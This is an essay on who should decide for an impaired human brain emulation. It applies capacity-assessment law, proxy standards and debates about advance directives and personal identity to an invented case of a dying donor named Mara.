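# Who decides for a human brain emulation that cannot decide for itself

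## What an emulation is and why someone may have to decide for it

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is software that reproduces the causal workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The person whose brain is scanned is called the donor. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but the idea has had a technical literature since at least 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it. Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, later pointed out that the first human emulations might not work properly. One of them might run, and perhaps feel, without understanding its situation or being able to make decisions about it. Someone else would then have to decide for it.

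When a hospital patient cannot make a decision about treatment, relatives, courts and advocates all have roles in the decision. Those roles are the obvious place to look for guidance on deciding for an emulation, but no human emulation exists yet, so applying them to one is still an argument from analogy.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what a brain does, mapping its structure, and running a model that combines the two. Recording requires a living brain. Electrodes or fluorescent indicators register neurons as they fire, which shows modellers how the cells respond to one another. A wiring diagram doesn't show this. After death, technicians map the brain by preserving it chemically, removing it, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and imaging each section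 under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then write equations for the neurons, connect them according to the map, tune them against the recordings and run the resulting model, ideally attached to a simulated or robotic body.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model of a brain a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. It would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They also set a minimum standard for emulations, including nearly all of the brain's neurons and an accurate wiring diagram. They warn that a model can meet this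 standard without being a faithful copy, so a badly damaged emulation can still be an emulation.

The mapping step makes scanning destructive. Non-destructive methods such as functional MRI and EEG leave the donor alive and cover the whole brain, but they record far less detail and cannot resolve individual neurons. Several projects use such scans to build what they call digital twins. 张 (Zhang, 2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, describes models of 6,986 people's brains, each with 90 interconnected regions tuned until the model's virtual MRI signal resembled the person's own. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. These models are not emulations in the sense used here because they do not reproduce an individual brain neuron by neuron.

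With a destructive scan, the donor is dead before anyone learns how the emulation turned out, so the person best placed to say what should happen next cannot be consulted. Sandberg, in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, compared the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success.

No human brain emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest so far in September, covering the roughly 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. *State of Brain Emulation* reported in 2025 that people had fully checked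 only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any species. In March 2026 the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*), but the company's own technical account two days later called the system a work in progress. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, reported an estimate of three to eight years for fly and zebrafish emulations and "a few decades" for a human one.

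### Why an early emulation might be impaired

Tracing errors are the simplest reason an emulation might be unable to decide for itself. If the software loses a neuron between slices, the model has a broken connection unless someone notices, and checking dense mammalian tissue is slow and expensive. If illness had already damaged the donor's brain, even an accurate copy would presumably have the same damage.

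More fundamentally, the scan leaves things out. Electron microscopy shows where neurons meet but little about the receptors, ion channels and chemical messengers that determine how strongly one cell affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues list other things an emulation might need, including hormones, supporting cells called glia, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with use. Researchers don't yet know which of these matter. Better equipment seems unlikely to remove the guesswork for human brains soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary published with the full report, predicts that physical limits on recording will force researchers to extrapolate from partial data.

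Eon's fly is a small example of what an emulation can omit. Its neurons are simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that learning, internal state and hormonal change are largely missing, although a living fly reacts differently to the same taste when it is hungry, aroused or full. A human emulation with the same gaps might keep the memories already present in the donor's wiring but be unable to form new ones, or it might have no working counterpart to the chemistry of mood.

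People disagree about how bad such gaps would be. In the discussion below *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's claim, one reader argued that brains should tolerate an imperfect copy, because artificial neural networks survive pruning, added noise and rounded-off numbers, and brains evolved in noisier conditions. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a missing signalling pathway pushes the entire model the same way, much as a tiny dose of LSD alters a whole brain. The first reader answered that a fault of that size should show up in small samples of tissue, before anyone ran a full brain. That may be right for known pathways, but it is less reassuring about pathways that nobody has thought to test. Those are the most likely to leave an emulation globally disturbed, rather than missing a specific function that could be repaired.

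An emulated brain would also need an emulated body and surroundings to function properly, as Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* points out. Eon's engineers connected brain to body through a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain, and partly chose the links by hand. A person whose emulated body was connected that crudely might be nearly blind or numb. They might also understand a question fully but have no way to answer it.

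A poor body can also mislead observers in the other direction. Eon's virtual fly came with controllers that could already make it walk and groom, and the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on brain emulation, wants tests of a model's internal activity as well as its outward performance. Similarly, if a human emulation's simulated face defaulted to a pleasant expression, relatives could mistake the animation software's output for contentment.

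### Sandberg's warning, and who doubts it

Sandberg raised the problem of impaired emulations around the time he published *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), his survey of the field's ethics. He told Live Science that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of", and that researchers might be ethically forbidden to shut them down. He was unsure whether researchers could store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, he said that an emulation might have rights and yet have an existence not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. BioEdge also quotes him worrying about a growing population of emulation "patients" with no realistic prospect of a cure.

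The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further in a 2003 argument that Gizmodo quotes, saying that nobody should build conscious machines. He compared building the first ones to deliberately engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for research, and observed that the machines would have no representative on any ethics committee. Sandberg's warning is narrower but more useful for the question of who decides, because it concerns a damaged emulation that already exists.

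Both men assume that an emulation may be conscious and may matter morally, and the whole question of proxies depends on that assumption. Some philosophers reject it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on the way information passes between electrical and chemical form. If so, software that copied only what neurons do would feel nothing. John Searle appealed to the brain's "biological causal powers". Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores a different possibility, that deleting an emulation could differ morally from killing a person even if nobody ever settles whether emulations are conscious.

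Given this doubt, Sandberg recommends playing safe and treating an emulation as though it had the mental life of its original. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, reason similarly about Emma, an imagined artificial mind. They write that it would be reasonable to put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's below 1%. These figures are judgements, and damage to an emulation adds further doubt, because the missing parts might be the ones that feeling depends on. But even a modest chance that an emulation is conscious makes it a serious matter to delete it carelessly, and just as serious to leave it running in distress.

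### The case of Mara

In an invented case, Mara, who is 61 and dying, signs an instruction telling a laboratory to stop her emulation "if I am no longer myself". The laboratory then scans her brain, a process that destroys it. The emulation recognizes her husband's voice, but it loses track of its thoughts within seconds and cannot remember a question long enough to answer it. On some days it seems content and on others frightened. Her husband wants to keep it running, her daughter wants to stop it, and the laboratory wants more data because it has never studied an emulation like this one.

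Here, "Mara" refers only to the donor. Her family might disagree about whether the emulation is also Mara, and calling it by her name would assume that it is.

Parts of the story have real counterparts. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) describes a method that fixes a brain chemically and stores it at −130°C, and discusses a terminal patient choosing it to "hit-pause" on further damage. A patient who chose this in the hope of later emulation would be in something like Mara's position, consenting to a future that nobody could describe to them.

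### The decisions, and who might make them

Someone must choose among four options. They can continue the emulation, which means paying for hardware and accepting whatever it goes through. They can pause it, keeping its exact state so that it can restart. They can modify it, which covers any deliberate change to its mind, from repairing damaged memory to making it less afraid. Or they can delete it, destroying its state so that it cannot restart. The word "stop" in Mara's instruction could mean either pausing or deleting, a choice that a dying patient who refuses a ventilator doesn't need to make.

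A proxy is anyone with authority to make such a decision for someone who lacks the capacity to make it. Mara's husband or daughter might be one, as next of kin. A guardian is a proxy whom a court appoints and supervises. An independent advocate is someone with no stake in the outcome who represents the emulation's wishes and interests, usually without power to decide.

The laboratory controls whether the emulation runs, but it has no obvious claim to be the proxy. Chomanski discusses this difference between power and authority, quoting Sandberg's remark that anybody with access to the system could erase or change the emulation. He starts from a definition on which one party is vulnerable to another when it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. Mara's emulation needs a running computer, only the laboratory supplies one, and nothing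 yet stops the laboratory from switching it off. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. More suppliers would reduce it, and so would limits on the supplier's discretion.

Chomanski tests the idea with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that the man who accepts will control a device that can kill the child or rewrite its personality. Chomanski finds the offer permissible in a world of perfectly just people and plainly wrong in a world of cruel ones. The device gives the same power in both worlds, but others can be expected to use it differently, so he regards the protection of emulations as a problem of institutional design more than of individual conscience. Giving somebody other than the laboratory a say over Mara's emulation is one such design.

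People can have a say in different ways. The decision-maker makes the choice that takes effect. An adviser gives a view that the decision-maker should hear but may reject. Someone with a veto can block a choice but cannot replace it with another. If Mara's husband decides and her daughter advises, he can keep the emulation running even if the daughter objects. An advocate who reported that the emulation was frightened most evenings might change his mind, but could not overrule him.

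Vetoes are less straightforward, because their effect depends on what happens when nobody agrees. Suppose a husband wants the emulation to run, a daughter wants it stopped, and each has a veto. If the emulation runs by default, he can block every proposal to stop it, and if it is paused by default, she can block every proposal to restart it. A patient who breathes unaided stays alive unless something intervenes, but an emulation has no such natural default. Whoever writes the laboratory's rules has to choose one, and in a divided family that choice may matter more than the choice of proxy.

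None of these people should have a say over the emulation's life merely because it is confused. A proxy may decide only when the emulation lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision and to communicate a choice. It is doubtful that Mara's emulation has this capacity, because its memory lasts only a few seconds. But a fault in the simulated voice or hearing could make an emulation that has this capacity seem just as confused.

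## How to tell that an emulation cannot decide for itself

Doctors and courts judge decision-making capacity one decision at a time. A patient with a fever may be unable to follow an explanation of heart surgery but still able to refuse a blood test, and by the next morning she may be able to follow the explanation. Similarly, if an assessor found in March that Mara's emulation could not choose between repair and deletion, that finding would not show whether it had the capacity to request a pause in April.

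### The legal starting point

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* takes this approach in England and Wales. Under section 1, others must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. They may treat her as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help her have failed, and not merely because she makes an unwise choice. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give two examples of help: choosing a setting where the person is comfortable, and having an expert help her express her views.

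Under the test in section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Section 2 requires that inability to come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, whether temporary or permanent. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely from her appearance, or from behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions.

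Parliament wrote the Act for human beings, so the Act could guide the treatment of an emulation only by analogy. The presumption of capacity is the hardest part to apply. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, ties it to the belief that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions, which might be false of the first emulations. But the presumption also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a decision away from someone, and that seems worth keeping however common damage turns out to be. A known scanning error would be a good reason to assess an emulation, as dementia is for a patient, but it would not by itself show that the emulation lacks capacity. According to Appelbaum, no diagnosis that leaves a patient conscious invariably predicts incapacity.

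### The abilities an assessor looks for

American clinicians generally look for four abilities, which Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The patient has to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. The English list has a separate heading for memory but not for appreciation. An emulation could fail on either, so an assessor would do well to check memory along with the four American abilities.

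Doctors test understanding by asking a patient to repeat the explanation in her own words. Mara's emulation would need to understand the difference between a pause and deletion. It would also need to know what happens if it gives no answer, because the consequences of failing to decide are relevant information under section 3 of the Act. For an emulation, those consequences depend on the laboratory's default. The explanation can be as simple as the listener needs, with pictures if they help.

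Mara's emulation most obviously fails on memory. Under the Act, a person who can hold the information only briefly may still be able to decide, but they must hold it for as long as the decision takes. This emulation forgets the question before it can answer.

Appreciation means applying the facts to oneself. A patient who can recite the dangers of gangrene but insists that her black foot is healthy understands the facts without appreciating them. Mara's emulation might believe that it is lying in a hospital bed, recovering from an operation, and would then misjudge what stopping meant. An assessor should first find out whether anyone has told it otherwise, and should then ask it to agree only that it runs on a computer, that the laboratory can pause it, and that part of its memory doesn't work. Philosophers dispute whether such an emulation would still be Mara, so it should not fail the test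 for taking a side.

To show what reasoning requires, Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman who refuses to have a gangrenous foot amputated. She says she has lived long enough and would rather die with her body whole. Her doctor has noticed that she is increasingly confused and suspects she is depressed. Appelbaum concludes that she may refuse if she has the four abilities, because the test concerns how she reaches her choice, and patients have a right to make unreasonable choices. So an emulation would not show that it couldn't reason just by asking to be deleted, or by wanting to continue an existence its family found pitiful.

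A patient can communicate a choice without speaking, but frequent reversals may be evidence that she cannot decide for herself. Mara's emulation might answer differently when it is contented than when it is frightened. The assessor would have to find out whether the emulation was wavering or the laboratory had changed something between sessions.

How well a person must perform depends on the stakes. Appelbaum defends this "sliding scale", which some commentators reject, and would expect the woman with gangrene to perform relatively well because her refusal may kill her. Similarly, an emulation would have to perform better to choose deletion than to choose a pause. But the stricter test is not necessarily the more cautious one, because an emulation in constant distress that asks for deletion and fails the test may remain in distress.

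### Three explanations for silence

An emulation that doesn't respond may have no experience at all, in which case it might need no protection. It may feel things but lack the capacity to decide, like a patient with severe dementia, in which case it needs a proxy. Or it may fully understand the question but have no working way to answer, in which case it needs an engineer to fix the fault. The English test fits this last case poorly. Section 3 treats a person who cannot communicate as unable to decide, but section 2 requires a cause in the mind or brain, and a broken speech program is arguably in neither.

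Neurologists face the same problem with brain-injured patients. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 case in which Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. While she lay in an MRI scanner, they asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her apartment. Her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did.

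In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden responses to commands in 353 adults at six centres. Within seven days of a standard bedside examination, staff asked each patient to perform a task, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, while fMRI or EEG recorded brain activity. The tasks demanded minutes of sustained attention, and the centres automated the analysis to limit wishful interpretation. Of the 241 patients who had shown no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Examiners had classed 28 of those 60 as unconscious, with a bedside diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

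The method also misses many people, detecting only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside. Using both fMRI and EEG seems to help. Hidden responses appeared in 46% of the unresponsive patients who had both, against 15% of those who had only one, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The overall figure of a quarter is also uncertain. Rates at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%, and Mass General Brigham, Bodien's hospital system, acknowledges that many patients joined because relatives had heard of the study and contacted the researchers.

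These numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for emulations, but they show that silence is weak evidence of incapacity, even when trained examiners observe it. A hidden response would not establish capacity either, since a patient who can imagine tennis on request may be unable to weigh up a treatment. If a silent emulation showed a hidden response, that would be a reason to build a better way to communicate with it and ask again before appointing a proxy.

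An emulation would be easier to test than a patient in one respect, because the laboratory could log every simulated neuron and compare the result with scans of the living donor imagining the same scenes. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from patients whose brains process speech without any evidence of conscious processing. The assessor would still need that distinction, because activity in the emulation's hearing regions when someone spoke to it would not be enough to show conscious processing.

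Better logging cannot show whether an emulation is conscious. Doctors infer awareness in a silent patient partly because her brain activity resembles that of healthy volunteers, who are plainly conscious. Assessors would have no emulation known to be conscious for comparison. A match with the donor's scans would indicate that the emulation handled the request as the donor's brain once did, but not whether it felt anything. Capacity tests cannot settle the question either, because an unfeeling emulation might pass them all. Sandberg's advice to play safe is a way to act despite that doubt.

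### What the operator can change

A doctor can sedate a patient into incapacity, or restore her capacity by treating a fever. An emulation's operator would have far more control. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, who write that people running simulated worlds might adjust a mind's psychological settings directly or go back to an earlier save point.

An emulation's running speed can also affect the assessment. At a tenth of normal speed, a six-second question would seem to the emulation to last about half a second, unless the software slowed the sound to match. An assessor who didn't know the speed might record the result as confusion. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can deal properly with the non-digital world.

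The same control could restore capacity. Appelbaum advises doctors to look for treatable causes before turning to a proxy, and to bring in a trusted companion if fear is the obstacle. For Mara's emulation, the simplest step might be to keep the question in view as text, so that it has less to remember, while her husband talks to it calmly. American law has begun to allow for such aids. Under Delaware's definition of *Capacity*, in force since September 2025, a person who needs "technological assistance" to make and communicate a decision can still have capacity. An assessor should try outside aids before anyone rewrites the emulation's memory software, because rewriting it alters the mind that is supposed to decide and so needs somebody's authority.

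Patients' capacity can fluctuate, so Appelbaum recommends at least two evaluations at different times, where possible, before a finding of incapacity. Saved states add a problem that doesn't arise with patients. An emulation might have been lucid in a state saved on Tuesday and be confused in the state now running. The laboratory could start Tuesday's state and question it, but it would be questioning a copy that has not lived through the days since. The copy's answer might be good evidence of what the confused emulation would want, but it would not show that the confused emulation could decide. Any finding should therefore record the exact state that the assessor examined, along with its running speed, inputs and aids.

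An assessor could also ask the emulation the same question many times, restarting it from the same saved state each time. If the software is deterministic, identical inputs will produce identical answers, so she would have to vary the wording or the order of the options. Consistent answers would then be stronger evidence than a doctor can normally get. But every run might be another frightening experience for the emulation, and a laboratory that wanted a yes could ask fifty times and report only the one yes it got.

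### Who should carry out the assessment

Engineers who know an emulation well may still fail to notice that it cannot decide for itself. Doctors often assess their own patients, and Appelbaum sees an advantage in that because they know the patient and the treatments. A laboratory could say the same of its engineers. But Appelbaum also cites a study of 302 medical inpatients which estimated that as many as 48% could not validly consent to treatment. The teams caring for them had noticed only about a quarter of those patients.

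The laboratory also has a stake in the result. In Mara's case it wants more data, and either finding might suit it. It could declare the emulation capable and rely on the emulation's agreement to further study, or declare it incapable and look for an obliging proxy.

Medical research has a milder version of this conflict. In *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, the psychiatrist Scott Kim suggests that conflicts of interest may be one reason capacity judgements vary so much, and tells researchers to consider whether an independent assessor should make them. Paul (2024) warns that researchers who help someone decide whether to take part in a dementia study may have a conflict of interest. Unlike those researchers, a laboratory running an emulation could control how clearly its subject thinks during the interview, and it would also hold the logs that might expose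 interference. This is the strongest reason for the laboratory not to assess capacity alone.

An outside assessor would still need the engineers to explain the logs and operate the equipment. The engineers could supply records and technical help, while the assessor chooses the settings for each session and judges whether the emulation can decide for itself.

An independent assessor's answer may still be unreliable. Kim reports that 52 psychiatrists watched a video of a man with Alzheimer's disease discussing a drug trial. About 60% judged him capable of consenting and 40% did not, though the researchers had deliberately chosen a borderline case. In a later study, five judges assessed 181 people's capacity to consent to a drug trial and were unanimous about only 45% of them.

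Explicit criteria make assessments more consistent. Appelbaum describes research in which doctors' agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.46 after they received specific legal standards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a decision as grave as deletion, these results support having at least two assessors apply the same written criteria separately. Two assessors could still agree and be wrong. Appelbaum notes that even for patients there is no clear standard for checking a clinical finding, and the first people to assess an emulation would have no earlier cases to learn from.

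### Choosing who speaks for it

An emulation that cannot weigh a repair against its risks may still know whom it trusts. *Have the conversation early*, in The Hospitalist, describes a study in which Kim and colleagues tested for the equivalent ability in 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. Five psychiatrists independently watched interviews with all 188 and found 106 unable to consent to a lower-risk drug trial, but 40 of those (38%) could still appoint someone to make research decisions for them. Of the 157 who could not consent to a riskier trial involving brain surgery, 86 (55%) could still appoint someone.

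American law also tends to set a lower standard for choosing a proxy than for making a medical decision. *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* (Appel, 2022) found that no American jurisdiction applied the same standard to both, and that those addressing the point all suggested a lower one for choosing a proxy. Vermont, for instance, required a basic understanding of what it means for someone else to decide and of who would be suitable. Mark Navin and colleagues, whose proposal Appel discusses, would require only a consistent choice and a basic grasp of what the chosen person does. The standard still matters, because it could let in the wrong person if set too low or exclude the right one if set too high.

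Mara's emulation recognizes her husband's voice, but recognizing him is not the same as choosing him to make its decisions. An assessor could offer it her husband, her daughter and a stranger, explain in one sentence that the person it picks will make decisions for it, and repeat the test on different days. The emulation could choose consistently without remembering earlier sessions, but it would have to understand the sentence each time for long enough to answer. The assessor would also need to know who had been visiting, because the laboratory controls whom the emulation meets and could make one relative familiar and the other unfamiliar.

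Appel recommends closer scrutiny when a patient replaces someone she named earlier, and the closest scrutiny when no event explains the change. Suppose Mara had named her daughter before the scan and the emulation now picked her husband. Becoming an emulation is an event, but it makes the change harder to interpret. The emulation might have reconsidered after spending weeks with her husband, or the scan might have lost whatever made Mara prefer her daughter.

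If the emulation cannot choose someone to decide for it, its likes and fears still count as evidence. Kim describes a small study in which 34 people with Alzheimer's disease and 14 people without it said whether they would join four kinds of research. The people with Alzheimer's were less willing to join a drug trial, but the groups' answers did not differ significantly for the other three kinds, one of which involved brain surgery. A failed capacity test is therefore a poor reason to disregard what an emulation seems to want, especially about an existence that Mara never experienced.

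## Whether the donor's wishes bind the emulation

Suppose two assessors have tested Mara's emulation and agree that it cannot choose whether to keep running or be paused, repaired or deleted. Its proxy must choose instead, and would naturally start with Mara's signed instruction to stop the emulation "if I am no longer myself". Medical ethics usually ranks the standards a proxy should use, on the assumption that the patient is the same person who signed the instruction. That assumption is open to dispute when the patient is an emulation.

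### Three standards for a proxy

The order comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Their paper *Deciding for Others* (1986) treated decisions for incapacitated elderly people as a choice among ethical principles, and their later book of the same name ranked the principles. Lawrence (2009) summarises the ranking in a commentary also titled *Deciding for Others*, after the book. A proxy should begin with any advance directive, meaning instructions the patient gave while capable. If there isn't one, the proxy uses substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen if capable. If that is impossible, the proxy chooses what is in the patient's best interests.

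Each standard requires different evidence. To follow a directive, the proxy needs the document, some assurance that the person who wrote it was capable of making the decision at the time, and an interpretation of what it covers. Substituted judgment requires knowledge of the patient's values, past decisions and remarks, and even close relatives often guess wrongly about what the patient would want. To judge best interests, the proxy looks mainly at the patient's present condition and prospects, including pain, comfort and the chance of recovery.

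The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains the usual defence of this order. Doctors defer to a capable patient even when they think she is choosing badly, and they owe her the same respect after she loses capacity. A directive can record her actual choice. Without one, a proxy uses substituted judgment to reconstruct the choice she would have made, and falls back on best interests only when nobody knows enough about her to do that. But the law first developed directives and substituted judgment for patients who had lost consciousness, such as those in a persistent vegetative state. Such patients have no present wishes or pleasures for an old instruction to conflict with. Mara's emulation, which seems content on some days and frightened on others, may have both.

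Even a plain directive leaves someone with decisions to make. Lawrence discusses Mr. Abbot, a fictional 70-year-old with dementia who enjoys his walks, music therapy and visits from his family. Years earlier he wrote that he would not want resuscitation if he became demented and could no longer recognise his family or friends. Now he has pneumonia and will probably need a breathing tube, and his children want him to have it. Lawrence points out that inserting a tube may not count as resuscitation. It is also unclear whether Mr. Abbot meant his directive to apply from the first bad day on which he failed to recognise someone, or only once the good days had stopped. Lawrence concludes that the family should decide. Mara's instruction is vaguer than Mr. Abbot's, and her family disagrees about what to do.

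### The argument for obeying Mara's instruction

The argument that Mara's instruction is binding assumes that a capable person may bind their later self, that the emulation is Mara's later self, and that Mara had the emulation's current situation in mind when she signed. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument does not show that the proxy has a duty to obey the instruction, though the instruction may still be useful evidence.

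The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote the best-known defence of binding one's later self. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues for respecting even choices that seem bad for the person making them, because autonomy lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values. He prefers this justification to the claim that people usually know their own interests best, which gives advance directives little support because people are poor judges of what will suit them in a condition they have never experienced. On his account, someone who refuses in advance to have her life prolonged in dementia is choosing what kind of life she will have led. Dworkin calls this authority over a later, incapable stage of one's life "precedent autonomy".

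Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is dying and pleads for blood while still in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, because he is entitled to change his mind. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he will be appalled to have had it when he recovers his senses, Dworkin argues that giving him blood would violate his autonomy. The man wants the transfusion in both cases, but in the second he has lost the capacity to revoke his earlier decision.

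Dworkin applies the same reasoning to permanent dementia and admits that the result is austere. If a patient signed a refusal of treatment years ago and now pleads to live, respect for his autonomy requires his carers to withhold treatment. They may be unable to bring themselves to do that, or have other good reasons to treat him, but Dworkin says that treating him would go against his autonomy.

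*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* rejects this view and argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires we can attribute to them now. A sleeping woman still wants what she wanted at bedtime, but a woman with severe dementia may have lost her old wish. It can be hard to tell whether she has, since people with severe dementia occasionally "wake up" with their earlier attitudes intact. Mara's emulation might likewise still contain whatever in her brain lay behind her wish but be unable to access it because of a fault, or the scan might have missed it. Nobody can yet tell from a wiring diagram which of these has happened. If engineers could repair the fault, however, the emulation would be more like the deranged Witness than like a patient with dementia, and the proxy could hope to ask the emulation itself.

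### Whether the emulation is Mara

Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but he concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if that were wrong. Brock (1996) explains why in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*. People may choose their own treatment but not a stranger's, so if the patient is no longer the person who made the earlier choice, that choice has no more authority over her care than anybody else's preference.

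Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, argues that a person and a software copy of their mind are one person. She calls the copy a mindclone and expects engineers to build it from a "mindfile", a database of the person's recollections, beliefs and mannerisms, rather than from a brain scan. In *What Are Mindclones?*, she holds that identity is a pattern of thinking, which can exist in two places much as a telephone puts a voice in two places. She expects most originals and mindclones to synchronise their memories constantly. If they stopped and lived apart for years, she would still count them as one person, as you would still recognise a friend who had spent ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China.

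If Rothblatt is right, Mara was giving instructions about herself. But the friend who went abroad was one traveller with one body, so recognising him doesn't show that two separate minds can be one person. Rothblatt also says her critics argue in a circle by assuming that a person is a body, but her own argument assumes that a person is a pattern of thought, which they deny.

Even on Rothblatt's view, Mara's emulation might not be Mara. Her definition in *Mindclone Technoselves* requires experts to judge that the software mind is close enough to the original in personality, recollections, feelings and values to share its identity. An emulation that loses its thoughts within seconds might fail that test. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) also accepts that a revived version could ask the law to treat it as somebody new, which she compares to a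 no-fault divorce. Psychologists would testify that it differed enough from its predecessor. Mara's emulation cannot make this request, but a representative might make it on its behalf.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes the weaker claim that human brain emulations "can be conscious and constitute survival for an emulated human", and compares the experience to waking from a coma. Bostrom and Shulman put this forward very tentatively, and "can" allows that some emulations fail to do this. A coma patient who wakes with brain damage may still be the same person, but she has kept the same brain, whereas Mara's emulation has only what the scan and the modellers preserved.

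The question is harder if one scan can start several emulations. Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) reports that Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both defend uploading, would expand the concept of identity so that one identity can split. If identity can split, Mara is the earlier self of every emulation started from her scan, and her instruction might cover them all. But once two copies had separated, a lucid one could not sign an instruction for a confused one, just as a woman cannot sign for her twin.

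*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about what happens after a split. Some supporters of emulation think that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating one would be a death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a branch may be permissible as long as the memories survive somewhere. On the second view, the laboratory might delete the confused emulation and lose nothing that matters for Mara's identity, provided it kept the original scan. But the laboratory would then be ignoring whatever the confused emulation itself wants or feels.

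Wrigley's *Consent for others* summarises the two older accounts of identity that philosophers mostly argue over when they write about dementia. On the psychological account, you remain the same person as long as enough of your memory and mental life continues. On the animalist account, you are a human animal and last as long as its vital functions do. Animalism supports following the advance directive of a patient with dementia, because the patient is still the animal that signed it. Mara's directive would not bind her emulation on this account, because the scan destroyed the animal that signed it. On the psychological account, a faithful emulation might count as its donor. A badly damaged one can fail both tests, because it has neither the donor's body nor much continuity with the donor's mind.

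Some people would treat psychological continuity as a matter of degree. Brock reports that he and Buchanan saw good policy reasons for setting the threshold low, so that a patient who no longer recognises her family or remembers her own directive still counts as the person who wrote it. Mara's emulation recognises her husband's voice and might meet a low threshold. But a low threshold would let donors order the deletion of minds that had very little in common with them.

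Further evidence might not settle the question soon. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as its donor, and compares identity to fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, people might reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who acted as the father and was treated as such. DNA added a further fact that many people care about. Kent thinks that some future discovery about consciousness might similarly persuade many people that emulations are not their donors. Such a discovery would come too late for Mara's emulation if the laboratory had already deleted it on her instruction.

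### What practitioners expect

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies. Sixteen respondents (73%) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be revival, with continuity of experience, and 13 of them mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against it, including four who mostly or fully expected that emulation would not be revival. One was unsure.

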